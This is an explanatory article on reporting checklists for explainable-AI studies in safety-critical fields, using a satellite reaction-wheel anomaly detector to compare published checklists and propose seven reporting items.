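# Reporting checklists for explainable-AI studies in safety-critical domains

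## What an explainability study can show

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is the branch of machine-learning research that develops methods to help people understand why a model produces its outputs. In *The Role of XAI in Transforming Aeronautics and Aerospace Systems* (2024), Cantero, Galafate and colleagues trace the name to a programme that DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, started in 2016. Researchers now apply these methods in medicine, aviation, spaceflight and other safety-critical fields, where a wrong decision can kill people or destroy a vehicle.

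Part of the demand for explainable AI comes from users who hesitate to adopt a model they cannot question. *Towards Explainable and Secure AI for Space Mission Operations* (Kotowski, Wilczyński and colleagues, 2025) cites a survey of spacecraft operators in which lack of trust and the opacity of the models were the key barriers to wider use. Authors therefore have good reason to call a new model explainable, but the evidence for this claim varies widely. It may be a chart for a single alarm, or an experiment in which operators made decisions with and without the explanation. A reporting checklist lists the information a study should give so that readers can tell which kind of evidence it offers.

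### Predictors and explainers

The predictor is the model whose output needs explaining, and the explainer is the method that produces the explanation. *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2025), a review of 362 publications on how to evaluate explanations, also distinguishes the explainer from the explanation, since a good method can produce a bad explanation in a particular case.

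Suppose a satellite turns using four reaction wheels, which are heavy discs on electric motors. When a motor speeds up its wheel, the body of the satellite turns the other way. The satellite transmits each wheel's speed, motor current, commanded torque and bearing temperature, which makes sixteen channels in total. A detector processes these channels in short windows and raises an alarm when a window looks unlike normal operation. Next to the alarm, an operator on the ground sees a bar chart of how much each channel contributed to it. The tallest bar is for the motor current of wheel 3. That fits a worn bearing, because a motor needs more current to turn a wheel against friction, and the operator has to decide whether to take wheel 3 out of service.

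Capelli, de Souza Rosa and colleagues (2026), in *On-board Telemetry Monitoring in Autonomous Satellites*, built a detector much like this one, using sixteen channels from the four wheels of a European Space Agency (ESA) mission. Their predictor is an autoencoder, a neural network that encodes each window X as a list of numbers and then rebuilds the window from that list. The team trained it on normal windows only, so it rebuilds those well and tends to fail on unfamiliar ones. The anomaly score is the squared difference between the window and its reconstruction:

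s = ‖X − X̂‖²

The detector raises an alarm when s exceeds a threshold, which the team set so that fewer than one in a thousand normal windows causes a false alarm.

This network has about two million parameters, and nobody can tell from them why a given score is high. Explaining the score requires a post-hoc explanation, which an explainer computes after training for a model that wasn't designed to be readable. Other models are readable by design, such as the linear regressions, decision trees and sets of rules that Cantero and colleagues list. A rule such as "raise an alarm if the motor current is 20% above what the friction at this speed requires" is its own explanation. In *Physics-Informed Detection of Friction Anomalies in Satellite Reaction Wheels*, Penacho Riveiros, Bastianello and colleagues (2025) moved partway towards a readable design by combining a model of the wheel's friction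 with a classifier trained on simulator data. They reported an accuracy of around 95%.

Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a paper on the state of the field, prefer readable models wherever they are feasible, but accept that post-hoc methods are the only tools available for many modern models. A model that is readable by design avoids the risk that the explanation and the predictor disagree, but its readability doesn't show that an operator reads the rule correctly or makes better decisions because of it.

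### Kinds of explanation and their properties

A feature attribution gives each of an input's d features a number, which may be positive or negative, for its share in the output. The operator's bar chart is an attribution with d = 16. Two common post-hoc methods are LIME, which fits a simple model to the predictor's behaviour around one input, and SHAP, which divides one output into contributions from the features.

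An autoencoder's score is a sum of errors over channels, so a bar chart of the error in each channel adds up exactly to the score. The chart correctly shows where the error is, but it does not establish which channel drove the alarm. The network reconstructs all sixteen channels from one shared encoding, so a disturbance in the motor current can spoil the reconstruction of the temperature. An operator would therefore be wrong to read the chart as a list of causes.

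A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the input that would have changed the output. The explainer usually searches for the input x′ closest to the original input x for which the predictor gives a different answer. For the wheel, the explanation might be "with 10% less current in wheel 3 there would have been no alarm". Kotowski and colleagues built a service for ESA that plots the anomalous signal alongside a normal-looking counterfactual so that an engineer can compare them.

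Any explanation can be better or worse in several ways. Faithfulness, which Dembinsky and colleagues call fidelity, is how well the explanation matches what the predictor does. Plausibility is how well it matches what a human expert expects, whether or not the predictor works that way. Stability is how little the explanation changes under small, irrelevant changes to the input, such as a trace of sensor noise. An unstable explanation can still be faithful if the predictor itself is erratic. Some sources call stability "consistency", but Dembinsky and colleagues call it "continuity" and use "consistency" for getting the same explanation on repeated runs.

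An explanation's plausibility does not show whether it is faithful to the predictor. Suppose friction is rising in wheel 3, so an engineer expects its motor current to top the chart. If the predictor is sound and the explainer is faithful, it does. If the predictor has come to depend on a temperature channel unrelated to the fault, a faithful explainer puts temperature on top, and the engineer may well blame the explainer. An unfaithful explainer can produce the same chart from a sound predictor. The worst case is an unsound predictor with an explainer that favours, say, whichever channel has the largest raw values. Motor current may then top the chart again, and the engineer sees exactly what a sound system would have shown. Dembinsky and colleagues use a pair of heatmaps to illustrate that a person cannot tell a faulty explanation from a flawed model just by looking.

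A faithful explanation may not be useful. Moshkovitz and colleagues give the example of a map that correctly highlights a breast lesion in a mammogram. The map is of little use to a radiologist who has already found the lesion if it adds nothing about risk or what to do next.

### Method demonstrations and mission-support results

This suggests two kinds of result. A method demonstration shows that an explainer runs on a predictor and gives output with stated properties on chosen data. A mission-support result shows that people had better support for a named operational decision under conditions that represent the operation. In the wheel example, an experiment might ask operators to decide whether to retire a wheel, with realistic alarm rates and time limits. For a mission-support result, those who see the chart would have to decide correctly more often, or sooner, than those who see only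 the alarm.

These are working definitions, since no standard fixes either term, and many studies lie somewhere between them. Capelli and colleagues used real telemetry but synthetic faults. They added noise, offsets, spikes and other disturbances to normal windows, then measured how well the system recovered them. Their study is a method demonstration, though with better data than most. Kotowski and colleagues held workshops with intended users, ran their service on a dataset of controlled anomalies and had spacecraft operations engineers review the results. This goes further, because people who would use the explanations have looked at some. But reviewing an explanation at leisure differs from acting on one, and the review doesn't show whether anyone would have handled an anomaly better.

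### What one convincing chart establishes

Take a paper that describes the wheel detector and prints one chart, with the motor current of wheel 3 on top and a sentence saying that this agrees with engineering knowledge. Its readers have learned that the explainer runs on this predictor, that its output has a form people can read, and that for at least one alarm somebody (probably an author) found the output sensible. This is worth knowing, particularly for a new method. They have not learned:

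- whether the chart matches what the detector actually did;
- whether other alarms give equally sensible charts, since authors choose their examples;
- whether the order of the bars survives a little sensor noise;
- whether the detector finds real faults as well as it finds the one in the figure;
- whether an operator would read the chart as the authors do;
- whether the operator would decide better with the chart than with the alarm alone.

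An explanation may make a decision worse. Dembinsky and colleagues cite evidence that people trust a prediction more readily when it comes with an explanation, often without examining the explanation.

Two reviews suggest that most explainable-AI papers do not test their explanations with people. In *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) found 18,254 papers on explainable AI in a large literature database. Only 253 used terms in the title or abstract that suggested an evaluation with people, and 128 of those, or 0.7% of the total, had carried one out. The search misses user studies that the title and abstract do not mention in the right words, so the figure is probably too low, but Suh and colleagues note that even a tenfold error would leave only 7%. Moshkovitz and colleagues found that 11% of 617 papers from three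 leading machine-learning conferences claimed to test with people, while 56% claimed to test faithfulness. These figures are also rough, because a language model extracted the claims and agreed with a human reader in 88% of 25 spot checks.

Not every explainability paper needs a study with human participants. Moshkovitz and colleagues exempt research on how models work internally if it aims only at scientific understanding, and a developer hunting for a bug can often check an explanation by fixing the bug. But when a paper's central claim is that it helps operators or doctors, Suh and colleagues regard performance figures and a few example outputs as circumstantial evidence at best. Reporting was patchy even in the 128 studies that did involve people, 13 of which did not state how many took part.

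### Reporting, quality and certification

Medicine has worked on this sort of omission for decades. CONSORT, the first reporting guideline for clinical trials, appeared in 1996, and many others have followed for other kinds of study. The EQUATOR Network's *What is a reporting guideline?* defines a guideline as a checklist, flow diagram or structured text that guides authors in reporting a specific type of research, developed using an explicit method. It specifies the minimum information a reader needs to understand the study, repeat it, use it in a clinical decision or include it in a systematic review. The statistician Douglas Altman held that readers should not have to guess what the researchers did.

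A complete report can describe weak evidence. If the wheel paper states that the tests used three synthetic faults and that no operator saw the chart, it reports those points well, but the evidence that the chart helps operators is still weak. For this reason, Logullo, MacCarthy and colleagues (2020), in *Reporting guideline checklists are not quality evaluation forms*, say that checklists are guidance for writing. Researchers nevertheless turn them into scores. One assessor may then call a paper well reported if it covers 70% of the items, while another requires 80%, and two papers with the same percentage may have omitted different items. Puljak (2019), in *Reporting checklists are used as measurement tools for assessing quality*, acknowledges a related fault in her own earlier work, a total score that gave every item equal weight. With equal weights, leaving out a software version lowers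 the wheel paper's score as much as leaving out the fact that the faults were synthetic.

Judging a study's quality requires a separate tool from the one used to check its reporting. The medical review *Performance of large language models for extracting clinical data* used PROBAST+AI to assess the quality and risk of bias of the studies it covered, and TRIPOD+AI to assess how completely they were reported. Some documents cover both reporting and quality. For example, the explainability card in *Evaluating Explainability* (2025) has one section for describing the explainer and another for measuring its performance.

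Certification is even further from what an explainability study can show. ISO, the international standards body, defines it as written assurance from an independent body that a product, service or system meets specific requirements. To certify the wheel detector, outsiders would have to check the detector itself against requirements fixed beforehand, whereas a reporting checklist covers the paper and is usually filled in by its authors. An agency deciding whether to fly the detector would want much of the information in the checklist, but a completed checklist does not commit anyone to flying it.

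### The seven items

Logullo and colleagues expect a reporting guideline to come out of wide expert consultation. The following seven items did not, and are best taken as a working minimum for explainability studies in safety-critical fields. Published checklists already cover parts of this minimum.

1. Task: who uses the explanation, for which decision, and with how much time and authority?
2. Data provenance: where did the data come from, how did the authors select, label and split them, and which parts are simulated?
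3. Predictor: which model produced the output, and how well does it do its job before anyone explains it?
4. Explainer: which method produced the explanation, with which settings, and what shows that the explanation matches the predictor?
5. Physical constraints: do the outputs and explanations respect the laws that govern the system, and can the explainer run within the available hardware, power, time and bandwidth?
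6. Validation setting: in which environment, from synthetic data to live operation, did the authors test each claim, and does any readiness level they quote (a rank for how realistic that environment was) agree with it?
7. Missing evidence: what would the claims need that the study does not supply?

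## Published checklists and what they ask for

Four recent instruments cover parts of these seven items. Researchers at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) wrote one for explanations in medical imaging, and an Australian-led team wrote another for clinical decision support. Machine-learning researchers wrote the third for papers in their own field. The fourth, from Vilnius University, is for the metrics that other studies use to score explanations. None of the four comes from spaceflight or another branch of engineering, so they need some adapting to apply to the wheel detector.

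### A card for one explainer

The FDA researchers' paper, *Evaluating Explainability*, appeared as a preprint in June 2025 and in a journal in January 2026, with a disclaimer that it does not represent FDA policy. Its explainability card has a descriptive half with four fields:

- an overview of the explainer, with its name, type, reference and software version;
- the context of use, meaning the audience, the task and the model that the explainer is applied to;
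- limitations and recommendations, including the explainer's assumptions and the cases in which it fails;
- the validation setting, such as the design of any user study.

For the wheel detector, the context of use would be an operator on the ground deciding whether to retire a wheel. One limitation would be that a disturbance in one channel can spoil the reconstruction of another.

The other half of the card reports measurements on four criteria: consistency (stability), plausibility, fidelity (faithfulness) and usefulness. To demonstrate the criteria, the researchers compared two explainers on a breast-lesion detector, using 150 computer-generated mammograms, half of them with one lesion. Because the images were synthetic, the researchers knew exactly where each lesion was and could vary the X-ray dose, which would be unethical with patients. They trained the detector on fatty breast tissue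 with lesions of 7 mm radius, where it performed perfectly, and tested it on 5 mm lesions so that it would make some mistakes.

Both explainers produce heatmaps, which mark the parts of an image that mattered most. Eigen CAM computes the main patterns (principal components) in the network's internal feature maps. Ablation CAM removes parts of the network in turn and records how much the output changes.

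For stability, the researchers changed the dose or rotated the image and compared the heatmaps before and after. One of their measures was intersection over union, the area that two highlighted regions A and B share, divided by the area they cover together:

IoU = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

Two equal squares that overlap by half have an IoU of 1/3. The heatmaps changed noticeably even though the detector's accuracy held steady. But not all of the changes to the images were small, since the example printed in the paper is rotated by 50 degrees.

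For plausibility, the researchers measured how well each heatmap overlapped the real lesion, and Ablation CAM did clearly better. It also did better on faithfulness. Covering the region that Ablation CAM marked as most important lowered the detector's accuracy, while covering Eigen CAM's region left accuracy largely intact, which suggests that the detector had not relied on Eigen CAM's region. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because one of the paper's illustrations of high fidelity is an image where covering the region changed the heatmap but not the prediction. By the same reasoning, that result should count against the explainer. The journal version of *Evaluating Explainability* also acknowledges that accuracy can fall for several reasons, so it is an assumption that the fall reflects a change in the model's reasoning.

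The researchers did not evaluate usefulness. They say this requires studies with medical professionals, who could, for example, perform the task with and without the explanation. No radiologist took part in the case study, so it demonstrates the method but does not show whether either heatmap would help anyone read a mammogram.

The researchers want an explainer to pass the criteria in order (stability, plausibility, faithfulness) before it takes up clinicians' time. The card leaves the pass marks to each application. This order saves money, but putting plausibility ahead of faithfulness seems a mistake. The paper describes a flawed classifier that uses patient information in the background of an image to tell sick patients from healthy ones. A faithful heatmap would highlight the background, score badly on plausibility and be rejected at the second stage, even though it had exposed an unsafe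 classifier. A correct chart for the wheel detector could be rejected in the same way if it ranked an irrelevant temperature channel first. It would be safer to test faithfulness first and then treat low plausibility as a possible warning about the predictor.

### What clinicians want from an explanation

*Clinician-informed XAI evaluation checklist with metrics (CLIX-M)* (Brankovic, Cook and colleagues, 2025) gives much more space to the people who use the explanation. Its fourteen items are based on published research and a qualitative study by the Australian e-Health Research Centre on reducing ethical risks when developing clinical AI tools that explain their outputs.

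Purpose:

1. Purpose: what the explanations are for.

Clinical attributes:

2. Domain relevance: whether the factors shown matter to the clinical task.
3. Coherence: whether the explanation agrees with clinical knowledge and reasoning.
4. Actionability: whether a clinician can do something with it.

Decision attributes:

5. Correctness: what share of the explanations match a known right answer.
6. Confidence: how certain the explanation is, for example how much a feature's importance varies when the authors resample the data.
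7. Consistency: how far explanations change with design choices, and how far different methods agree.
8. Robustness: how the authors combined several explainers, if they did.
9. Causal validity: whether the explainer can capture causes or only correlations.

Model attributes:

10. Narrative reasoning: how the explanations relate to the course of a patient's illness.
11. Bias and fairness: what the explanations reveal about unequal treatment of patient groups.
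12. Model troubleshooting: how the main contributing features differ between correct and incorrect predictions.
13. Interpretation: what the findings mean in the light of earlier research.
14. Limitations: what the explainer cannot do.

The paper is slightly inconsistent about its items. Its summary table has "reasonableness" where the text has "coherence", and the text discusses narrative reasoning under decision attributes.

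The clinicians' influence is clearest in the items on relevance, coherence and actionability. Users rate each on a four-point scale, which for actionability runs from "not actionable" to "highly actionable". Brankovic and colleagues recommend asking several experts and advise against adding the three ratings together except to get a general impression of usability. This avoids the kind of total score that Puljak criticised in her own earlier work.

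Brankovic and colleagues give length of stay as one example. Patients who have been in hospital for a long time are more likely to deteriorate, so a model may give this variable a lot of weight, but a doctor can't act on it. They would let the model use such a variable but display it, if at all, only as optional context. That suits a busy ward, but if length of stay contributed most to a high risk score and the chart leaves it out, the chart no longer shows how the model produced the score.

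A more serious gap is that none of the fourteen descriptions requires a test of faithfulness, meaning whether the explanation matches the predictor. The correctness item compares the explanation with the truth about the patient, such as the actual location of a lesion. Several other items are justified by the finding that clinicians in the Australian study trusted explanations more when these matched their own reasoning or came with a measure of confidence. A system that combines an unsound predictor with an explainer that always shows what experts expect could therefore score well on coherence. Brankovic and colleagues recognize part of this problem. They note that an explanation can appear actionable without being causally valid, and they want authors to state that non-causal explanations cannot guide the choice of an intervention.

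The checklist's developers describe it as provisional and plan to refine it through a Delphi process, in which a panel of experts answers successive rounds of questions until its views converge.

### Five questions for a machine-learning paper

The checklist in the 2026 position paper by Moshkovitz and colleagues is shorter and harder to satisfy:

1. Does the paper define precisely what it sets out to explain, given the intended use and users?
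2. Could an experiment refute its main claim about explainability?
3. Does it test faithfulness in a way that fits its stated objective?
4. Does it describe a concrete real-world application?
5. Does it evaluate the explanations in the intended setting with people, or at least with a substitute measure that earlier work has validated for that task?

The wheel paper, with its single chart, names an application, and its definition may be good enough, but it fails the other three questions. These questions are closer to quality criteria than to reporting items, because a paper would still fail after reporting that no operator saw the chart. Moshkovitz and colleagues accept that perhaps no single paper meets all five, though they cite work that meets each one separately.

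They support the checklist with two surveys. In one, a language model answered twenty yes-or-no questions about the claims in each of 617 conference papers. Of these papers, 77% claimed a new method as their main contribution, 17% claimed to propose a new evaluation metric, and 11% claimed to formally define explainability or interpretability. About 76% claimed to demonstrate a concrete practical effect, such as finding a bug or improving a model. Only 11% included a study of people, which suggests that many of the practical claims rest on experiments without users.

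These percentages are uncertain because the model's 88% agreement with a human reader was measured on only 25 pairs of a paper and a question, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere between about 70% and 96%. Rare findings are especially vulnerable to error. If the model wrongly answered "yes" 12% of the time, it would report user studies in 12% of papers even if there were none. In practice, a user study is probably easier to recognise than a paper that is "primarily" about theory. The share of papers with user studies also stayed between 9% and 11% at all six conferences, although a systematic error could produce the same consistency. The share was about 19% when the team ran the same questions on papers from two more applied conferences, in computer vision and language processing.

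The second survey covered 34 researchers and practitioners who had used post-hoc methods, 24 of them from universities. Their practice was fairly informal:

- 18 chose a method because it was easy to implement or well documented, 16 because it was popular, and 10 because rigorous research supported it.
- 15 checked explanations against expert knowledge, 12 used a quantitative metric and 4 ran a user study.
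- 8 did not check correctness at all, and 5 of these assumed that the explanations were right because they matched expectations.
- 15 said they did not know how to check the quality of an explanation, and 13 had trouble fitting explanations into their existing work.

Respondents could choose several answers, so the numbers overlap. The most common check, comparison with expert knowledge, tests only plausibility. Even so, 26 of the 34 said the methods had helped them moderately or significantly.

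That last figure bears on the paper's main argument, that the field should put definitions and evaluation ahead of new methods. Moshkovitz and colleagues answer three objections to it. The first is that some existing methods may be so flawed that theory built on them would be wasted. They reply that they want clear goals and tests for future methods, and that these goals and tests do not depend on current methods. The second is that quick, imperfect methods help practitioners now, while theory takes years. They accept this but expect sound principles to save more effort in the long run. The third is that deep learning made rapid progress before it had a good theory, so explainability might do the same. They answer that deep learning had benchmarks on which everyone could see performance improve, and explainability has no comparable measure of progress.

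The paper gives two sound reasons to doubt that the 26 satisfied users are such a signal: people who found explanations useful may have been more willing to answer the survey, and earlier research found practitioners who were enthusiastic about explanations they had misunderstood. These reasons also show why satisfaction is a poor substitute for measured decisions. We can't determine from the survey how many of the 26 were mistaken.

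### Documenting the metric

Even a paper that reports a faithfulness score may leave readers unsure what the score means. Gipiškis and Kurasova (2026), in *Evaluation Cards for XAI Metrics*, reviewed eleven surveys of such metrics and found recurring problems. Papers introduced metrics without stating which property they measured, for example, and seldom discussed cases where two metrics disagreed. Their XAI Evaluation Card has twelve fields, which authors who propose a new metric would complete in an appendix:

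- identity: the metric's name, the property it is meant to measure, and whether the evaluation uses automatic tests, ordinary people or experts at work;
- scope: the model, data and type of explanation, together with the metric's assumptions;
- validation: available code, evidence that the metric works, ways to game it, and known failures;
- relationships: agreement with other metrics, what to do when they disagree, and limitations.

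Their worked example is the deletion test, which removes features from the input in order of their supposed importance, records the predictor's confidence after each removal, and takes the area under the resulting curve. If the explanation ranks the important features first, confidence should fall quickly. According to the completed card, the result depends heavily on what replaces a removed feature. Blacking out part of an image can make it so unnatural that confidence falls for that reason alone, and an explainer could exploit this to get a good score. The problem is worse for the wheel detector, which is designed to react to unfamiliar windows. Setting the motor current to zero may raise the anomaly score when a good explanation should make it fall.

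The card also has no field for stating whether a higher or lower score is better. In the example, the area under the curve is small when confidence falls quickly, but the completed card describes a high score as the good result.

### General guidelines for AI studies

These four instruments were designed to cover only part of a study. General guidelines for AI research cover whole studies, and they apply at different stages. REFORMS is a consensus-based checklist for research that uses machine learning in any science, from the choice of question and data to claims about how far the results generalise. TRIPOD+AI covers the development and testing of models that predict a patient's diagnosis or outcome. DECIDE-AI applies later, when clinicians first use a decision-support system with patients on a small scale. The nearest equivalent in spaceflight would be the first shifts on which operators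 work with the wheel chart.

General guidelines cover explanations only briefly. Brankovic and colleagues wrote CLIX-M partly because they found that TRIPOD+AI and similar checklists did not fully address how to evaluate explanations or use them in practice. *ELEVATE-GenAI* (Fleurence, Dawoud and colleagues, 2025), a newer guideline for language models in health economics, lists ten areas to report. Explainability is not one of them, though the guideline encourages authors to discuss it "where applicable" when describing the model. A study could therefore follow the guideline closely without reporting whether its explanations are faithful.

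An explainability study therefore needs both a general guideline and a specialised one. Using both also makes some gaps in the specialised checklists less serious, because researchers who describe their data under TRIPOD+AI do not need to describe them again under CLIX-M.

### The seven items against the four instruments

| Item | FDA researchers' card | CLIX-M | Five-point checklist | XAI Evaluation Card |
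|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Audience and task | Purpose, relevance, actionability | Intended use, users and application | No |
| Data provenance | No field | No item; a note on data quality | No | Type of data only |
| Predictor | Names the model | Errors and bias, as seen through explanations | No | Model architecture only |
| Explainer | Method, version, stability, plausibility, faithfulness | Several properties, but no test against the predictor | Faithfulness test | Documents the metric that scores it |
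| Physical constraints | No | No; notes on time pressure | No | Computing cost, where relevant |
| Validation setting | Design of the validation | No separate item | Test with people in the intended setting | Type of evaluation and its context |
| Missing evidence | Limitations and failure cases | Limitations | No | Limitations; reasons for fields marked "not applicable" |

The checklists are most similar in how they cover the task and the explainer. Even there, none has a field for how much authority the user has, which matters if an operator can recommend retiring a wheel but only a flight director can order it.

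No instrument has an item for physical constraints. The closest items are plausibility and coherence, which both depend on expert opinion. Engineers can often check an explanation against the laws that govern the system instead. For example, if a counterfactual for the wheel combines less motor current with the same speed, friction and commanded torque, a calculation can show that no real wheel would behave that way.

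The checklists cover hardware limits slightly better. Gipiškis and Kurasova want authors to report how much computing their methods require, where relevant, and Brankovic and colleagues warn that combining several explainers may take too long in urgent cases. An earlier set of guidelines for medical imaging included computational efficiency. The FDA researchers cite those guidelines as an inspiration for their simpler framework, but they leave efficiency out of their four criteria. That omission is understandable for a hospital with a good network connection, but a satellite may have to run the explainer on a small processor with little spare power.

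Three of the instruments ask for limitations, which overlap with missing evidence but do not replace it. A limitation usually describes a weakness in the method or data, whereas a statement of missing evidence names the test that a claim still needs. For example, the limitations section in the journal version of the FDA researchers' paper, *Evaluating Explainability*, discusses synthetic images, the choice of metrics and the lack of thresholds. It does not mention that usefulness went untested. Readers have to infer this from the abstract, which says that the case study covered the first three criteria.

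Software can find some omissions without help from authors. Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, a project on AI evaluation in general, gathered about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models and checked which details were absent. In 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric, the record lacked at least one setting needed to repeat the test. A similar tool could detect that the wheel paper gives no software version. Detecting that a sentence about helping operators requires an experiment with operators would be much harder, unless someone had first added a field for that requirement.

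The seven-item list combines what these instruments cover with what a spacecraft or another engineered system adds, and it is not a consensus standard. Physical constraints and missing evidence have the least support in the published instruments, so a panel of engineers, operators and reviewers would most need to examine those two items.

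## The task, the user and the decision

The first of the seven items, the task, describes the explanation's context of use. An operator might use a bar chart from the wheel detector to decide whether to take wheel 3 out of service, while a developer might use the same chart to decide whether to retrain the detector. If the tallest bar belongs to an irrelevant temperature channel, the developer has found a fault in the model, but the operator still doesn't know whether the wheel is failing.

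*Toward trustworthy healthcare AI* (Hekler and Buettner, 2026) describes a similar split in medicine. Patients want to know what a prediction means for their health and treatment, clinicians want to know whether it makes clinical sense, and regulators want enough transparency for people to oversee the system. An explanation that satisfies one group may not help the others, so a paper that calls its model "explainable" without naming a user leaves most of its claim unspecified.

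### What the task item should state

| Element | Wheel example | What readers cannot judge without it |
|---|---|---|
| User | Operator on shift, who advises the flight director | Whether the people in a test resemble the real users |
| Decision | Whether to recommend retiring wheel 3 | What "supports operators" means |
| Options | Keep the wheel, run a friction test, or retire it | Whether the explanation could change anything |
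| Time | Ten minutes, during one contact with the satellite | Whether a result obtained at leisure applies on shift |
| Cost of each error | Retiring a healthy wheel wastes a spare; keeping a failing one risks losing control of the satellite's direction | Whether a change in the pattern of errors is an improvement |
| Decision without the explanation | Operator uses the alarm, telemetry plots and written procedures | How much the explanation itself adds |

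The options matter because an explanation can only change a decision the operator is still free to make. If the mission's procedures require operators to switch off a wheel after every alarm, even a faithful chart can't change what happens to the wheel. The last row matters because operators already have other information. They can plot the motor current themselves, so the chart has to improve on those plots, perhaps by saving them a search through sixteen channels.

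Researchers who are unsure what users would do with an explanation can ask them. In *Evaluating Actionability in Explainable AI*, Mansi, Kim and Riedl (2026) interviewed nine doctors and five teachers, who talked through a realistic scenario using a mock-up of an AI system. They compiled a catalogue of 60 actions and the 12 kinds of information that people would rely on to take them. Developers can use it to write down which information should lead to which action, then check whether users behave that way. The participants described what they would do in an imagined situation, so the catalogue is a source of hypotheses about behaviour.

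Mansi and colleagues also distinguish the system's output from the user's decision and the eventual outcome. In their example, the system recommends 30 mg of penicillin, the doctor prescribes 50 mg, and the patient's pain eases. For the wheel, the output is the alarm, the decision is whether to keep or retire the wheel, and the outcome is what happens to the satellite. A good decision can have a bad outcome, for instance if a second wheel fails a week after operators rightly retire the first. Experimenters can avoid this element of luck by scoring each decision against a fault they created and therefore know about.

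### From trust to a testable claim

Authors often write that an explanation "helps operators trust the model". This claim doesn't specify a decision, and it's hard to say what result would refute it. It also implies that more trust is good in itself, though an attractive chart could increase trust in a detector that is wrong half the time. Hekler and Buettner separate trust, the confidence people place in a system, from trustworthiness, the properties that make it deserve that confidence.

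When asked what they would do with information about the variables a model used, one doctor interviewed by Mansi and colleagues said they would trust the application more, but conceded that this was "not an active verb". The catalogue classifies such answers as mental-state actions, separate from actions in the software or in the outside world.

A testable version of the wheel claim might read as follows, with invented figures:

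*In simulated alarms with a ten-minute limit, operators who see the chart, the alarm and the telemetry will decide correctly whether to retire the wheel in at least 90% of cases. Operators who see only the alarm and the telemetry will do so in 84%. The chart will not increase the number of failing wheels that operators keep in service.*

An experiment could refute any part of this claim. The claim is also better for being narrower than the original, because readers can accept that the chart works under a ten-minute limit without assuming that it would also work for a developer or on another spacecraft.

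### Four stages of evidence

Even when a study states its claim clearly, it may credit an explanation with an effect that something else caused. Suppose a mission introduces the detector and the chart on the same day, and operators make better decisions afterwards. The detector's alarm alone might account for all of the improvement.

Xu, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *When Does an Added Planning Capability Create Operational Value?*, address this problem in supply-chain planning, where companies keep adding forecasting models and control rules to their stock-ordering software. Their "observable evidence standard" credits an addition only if four things are observed: it is present in the system, it has an opportunity to act, it changes the plan, and the change has a consequence that matters for the intended aim.

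A test of the standard replayed public retail data and varied one addition at a time while holding the available information, constraints and cost rules fixed. One planning policy combined several forecasts and limited how quickly orders could change. Its average cost was lower than a simpler policy's on all three datasets, although the difference on one could have been due to chance. The limit on order changes came into use in 16.9% of comparisons but changed only 15 of 681 plans, so the savings came almost entirely from combining forecasts. Another addition, planning several periods ahead, did change plans. It lowered costs in several settings with long delivery times but raised them by 7.6% in one setting with tight capacity.

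These are simulations with cost weights that the researchers chose, so they show how credit can go astray and not how often it does in real companies. Xu and colleagues did not apply the standard to explanations. The following version for the wheel chart is an adaptation made here, and nobody has validated it:

1. Presence: the chart appeared on the operator's screen with the alarm.
2. Opportunity to act: the operator looked at the chart while more than one option was still open.
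3. Changed decision: the operator chose differently from how they would have chosen without the chart.
4. Consequence: the changed decisions were better, given the cost of each kind of error.

A paper that only prints a chart does not reach the first stage, presence, because no operator had the chart on a screen. Software logs can show that a chart was on an operator's screen, and a record of clicks or eye movements gives some evidence of opportunity.

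The third stage is harder with people than with planning software. Xu and colleagues could run the same planner twice, with and without an addition, but an operator who has seen the chart can't forget it. Experimenters can randomly assign operators to see the chart or not, which gives a fair comparison of averages, but averages can hide individual changes. If the chart leads operators to retire five wheels they would have kept and keep five they would have retired, the number of retirements stays the same. Experimenters can instead ask each operator for a decision before and after showing the chart. This reveals the individual changes, but it also gives operators a second chance to think, which might improve their decisions even without the chart.

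Xu and colleagues also want evaluators to set the smallest worthwhile effect in advance. In their cost comparisons, a difference had to exceed 1% of the reference cost to count. If an addition changes neither plans nor outcomes, they recommend keeping the simpler system unless another objective justifies the extra complexity. For example, an explanatory chart might leave decisions unchanged but let operators reach them in three minutes instead of eight, or make them easier to justify to a review board. Authors can claim such benefits if they name them beforehand and measure them.

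### When acceptance rises and decisions get worse

An explanation can increase trust without improving decisions. For example, suppose the detector raises 100 alarms, 80 of them right and 20 wrong. An operator decides correctly by accepting a right alarm or rejecting a wrong one.

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right alarms accepted | 72 of 80 | 78 of 80 |
| Wrong alarms accepted | 8 of 20 | 15 of 20 |
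| All alarms accepted | 80 | 93 |
| Correct decisions | 72 + 12 = 84 | 78 + 5 = 83 |

Someone who measured trust by counting accepted alarms would report a rise from 80 to 93, but correct decisions fall from 84 to 83. A difference of one decision could easily be chance in a real experiment, but operators also become much worse at telling right alarms from wrong ones. Without explanations, they accept 90% of right alarms and 40% of wrong ones, a gap of 50 percentage points. With explanations, they accept 97.5% and 75%, a gap of 22.5 points.

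Whether the explanations do harm overall depends on the cost of each error. Let M be the cost of rejecting a right alarm, and so missing a fault, and F the cost of accepting a wrong one. The total costs are:

without explanations: 8M + 8F

with explanations: 2M + 15F

The explanations lower the total cost if 6M is greater than 7F, so a missed fault must cost more than about 1.2 times as much as a false acceptance. However, the mission could also tell operators to accept every alarm without checking it. They would then miss no faults and accept all 20 wrong alarms, at a cost of 20F, which is less than the total cost with explanations once M exceeds 2.5F. The explanations are therefore the best of the three policies only when a missed fault costs between about 1.2 and 2.5 times as much as a false acceptance. A mission could not work out this range from a paper that reported only the rise in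 acceptance, or even only the fall in accuracy.

Asking operators how much they trust the detector would not solve the problem, because their answers needn't depend on whether they accepted the right alarms. Measuring trust has some value, since operators who refuse to look at a detector can't benefit from it. But more trust improves decisions only when the detector's advice is better than what the operator would have done alone.

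Medical research contains much more evidence on trust than on whether clinicians accept an AI's errors. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations. Trust or confidence rose in 24 of the 33 studies that measured it explicitly. Only six studies explicitly tested whether explanations stopped clinicians from accepting wrong predictions. Two found a benefit, two found harm, one found no effect and one had mixed results. In one of the studies that found harm, clinicians followed the AI in 86% of the cases it had misclassified. Both studies that found a benefit used explanations designed to counter over-reliance, for example by presenting contrasting arguments.

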